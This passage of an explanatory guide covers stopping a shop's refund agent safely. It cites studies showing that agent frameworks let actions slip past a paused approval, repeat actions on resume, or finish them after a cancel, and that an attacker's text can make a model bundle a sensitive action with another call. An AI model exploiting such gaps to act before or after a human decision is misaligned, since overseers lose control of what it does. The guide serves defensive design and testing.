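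The service could check every token with the authorisation server. Cancelling a token would then take effect immediately, but every request would depend on that server being available. Changing the server's signing key would invalidate all the old tokens, including those that employees and the nightly job are using, once each service stopped trusting the old key.

The refund service's own list of blocked names is the better choice for the shop, because it works even while the token is still valid. The shop can't add such a list to another company's service, so it should ask each supplier how long a cancelled token can keep working and write the answer next to step 2.

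### What a stop button does to work in progress

Developers often build agents with a framework, a ready-made harness that may include ways to pause, cancel or time out a run. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. Khan wrote small programs that recorded exactly when an action took effect, with no language model involved. None of the six met all the expectations their controls create.

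| Control | What an operator would expect | What Khan found |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing sensitive happens until a person decides | All five frameworks with approval before an action let another action from the same step run during the pause |
| Resume | Finished work doesn't run again | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action, while three other frameworks didn't |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could still finish its action |
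| Timeout | Nothing happens after the deadline | Results varied, and in CrewAI the error appeared only after the late action had finished |

Suppose the shop had built its harness on one of these frameworks. The agent proposes a $70 refund, which needs Priya's approval, and in the same step an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund and sends the email. Priya then rejects the refund, but the customer has already read that it is coming.

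How often this happens depends on the model. In tasks Khan designed to provoke it, GPT-4o put a sensitive action and another call in the same step in 14% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, an action got past the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, and the problem arose only when an attacker's text induced it. The everyday risk may therefore be low, but approval steps are partly meant to protect against attacks.

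Some of the frameworks avoided some of the faults, so better designs are possible. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't cancel. Khan's fix is a separate gate that holds actions during a pause, drops rejected ones, ignores repeats and blocks any that arrive after a cancellation. It prevented every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if every action has to pass through it.

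The shop's existing refund service can do this if it has a list of stopped runs and checks it in the same step that records a refund. A request from run 90318 that arrives three seconds after the stop will then fail, even if the harness hasn't finished shutting down. The email tool needs a similar check, or the agent can keep sending replies.

Delegated work is harder to stop because it may be running on another company's computers. *Airlock: Bounding the Multi-Agent Blast Radius*, which is unrelated to the virtual-machine design also called Airlock, compares ways to cancel such work. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may ignore a request to cancel. A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to one another, guarantees only an attempt to cancel and has no command that cancels everything. The shop should keep its own list of delegated tasks and treat each one as running until the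 shop has confirmed the outcome.

### Rehearse the stop

A stop that works while the agent is idle may fail while it is busy. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing the stop in every phase, including while the model is writing, while a tool is running, while an approval is open and during the wait before a retry. Some faults depend on split-second timing, so it repeats the tests for two of these phases 30 times. After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool call or model request has started and that no program the agent launched is still running. One of the paper's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found out why.

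The shop can rehearse stopping the agent on its copy of the system every few months, and whenever it updates the harness. The rehearsal should include a case where the refund service has sent a payment but hasn't received a reply. Stopping the agent won't recall that payment, so somebody has to look up its reference number at the provider and record what happened. The shop should also time each step. If cancelling the email account takes 25 minutes because only one person knows the password, the shop can fix that before a real emergency.

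After a real stop, the shop should find the cause, issue new credentials and cancel every approval that was open at the time. It should then run the whole test plan, switch the flag back on and start again with a small share of tickets.
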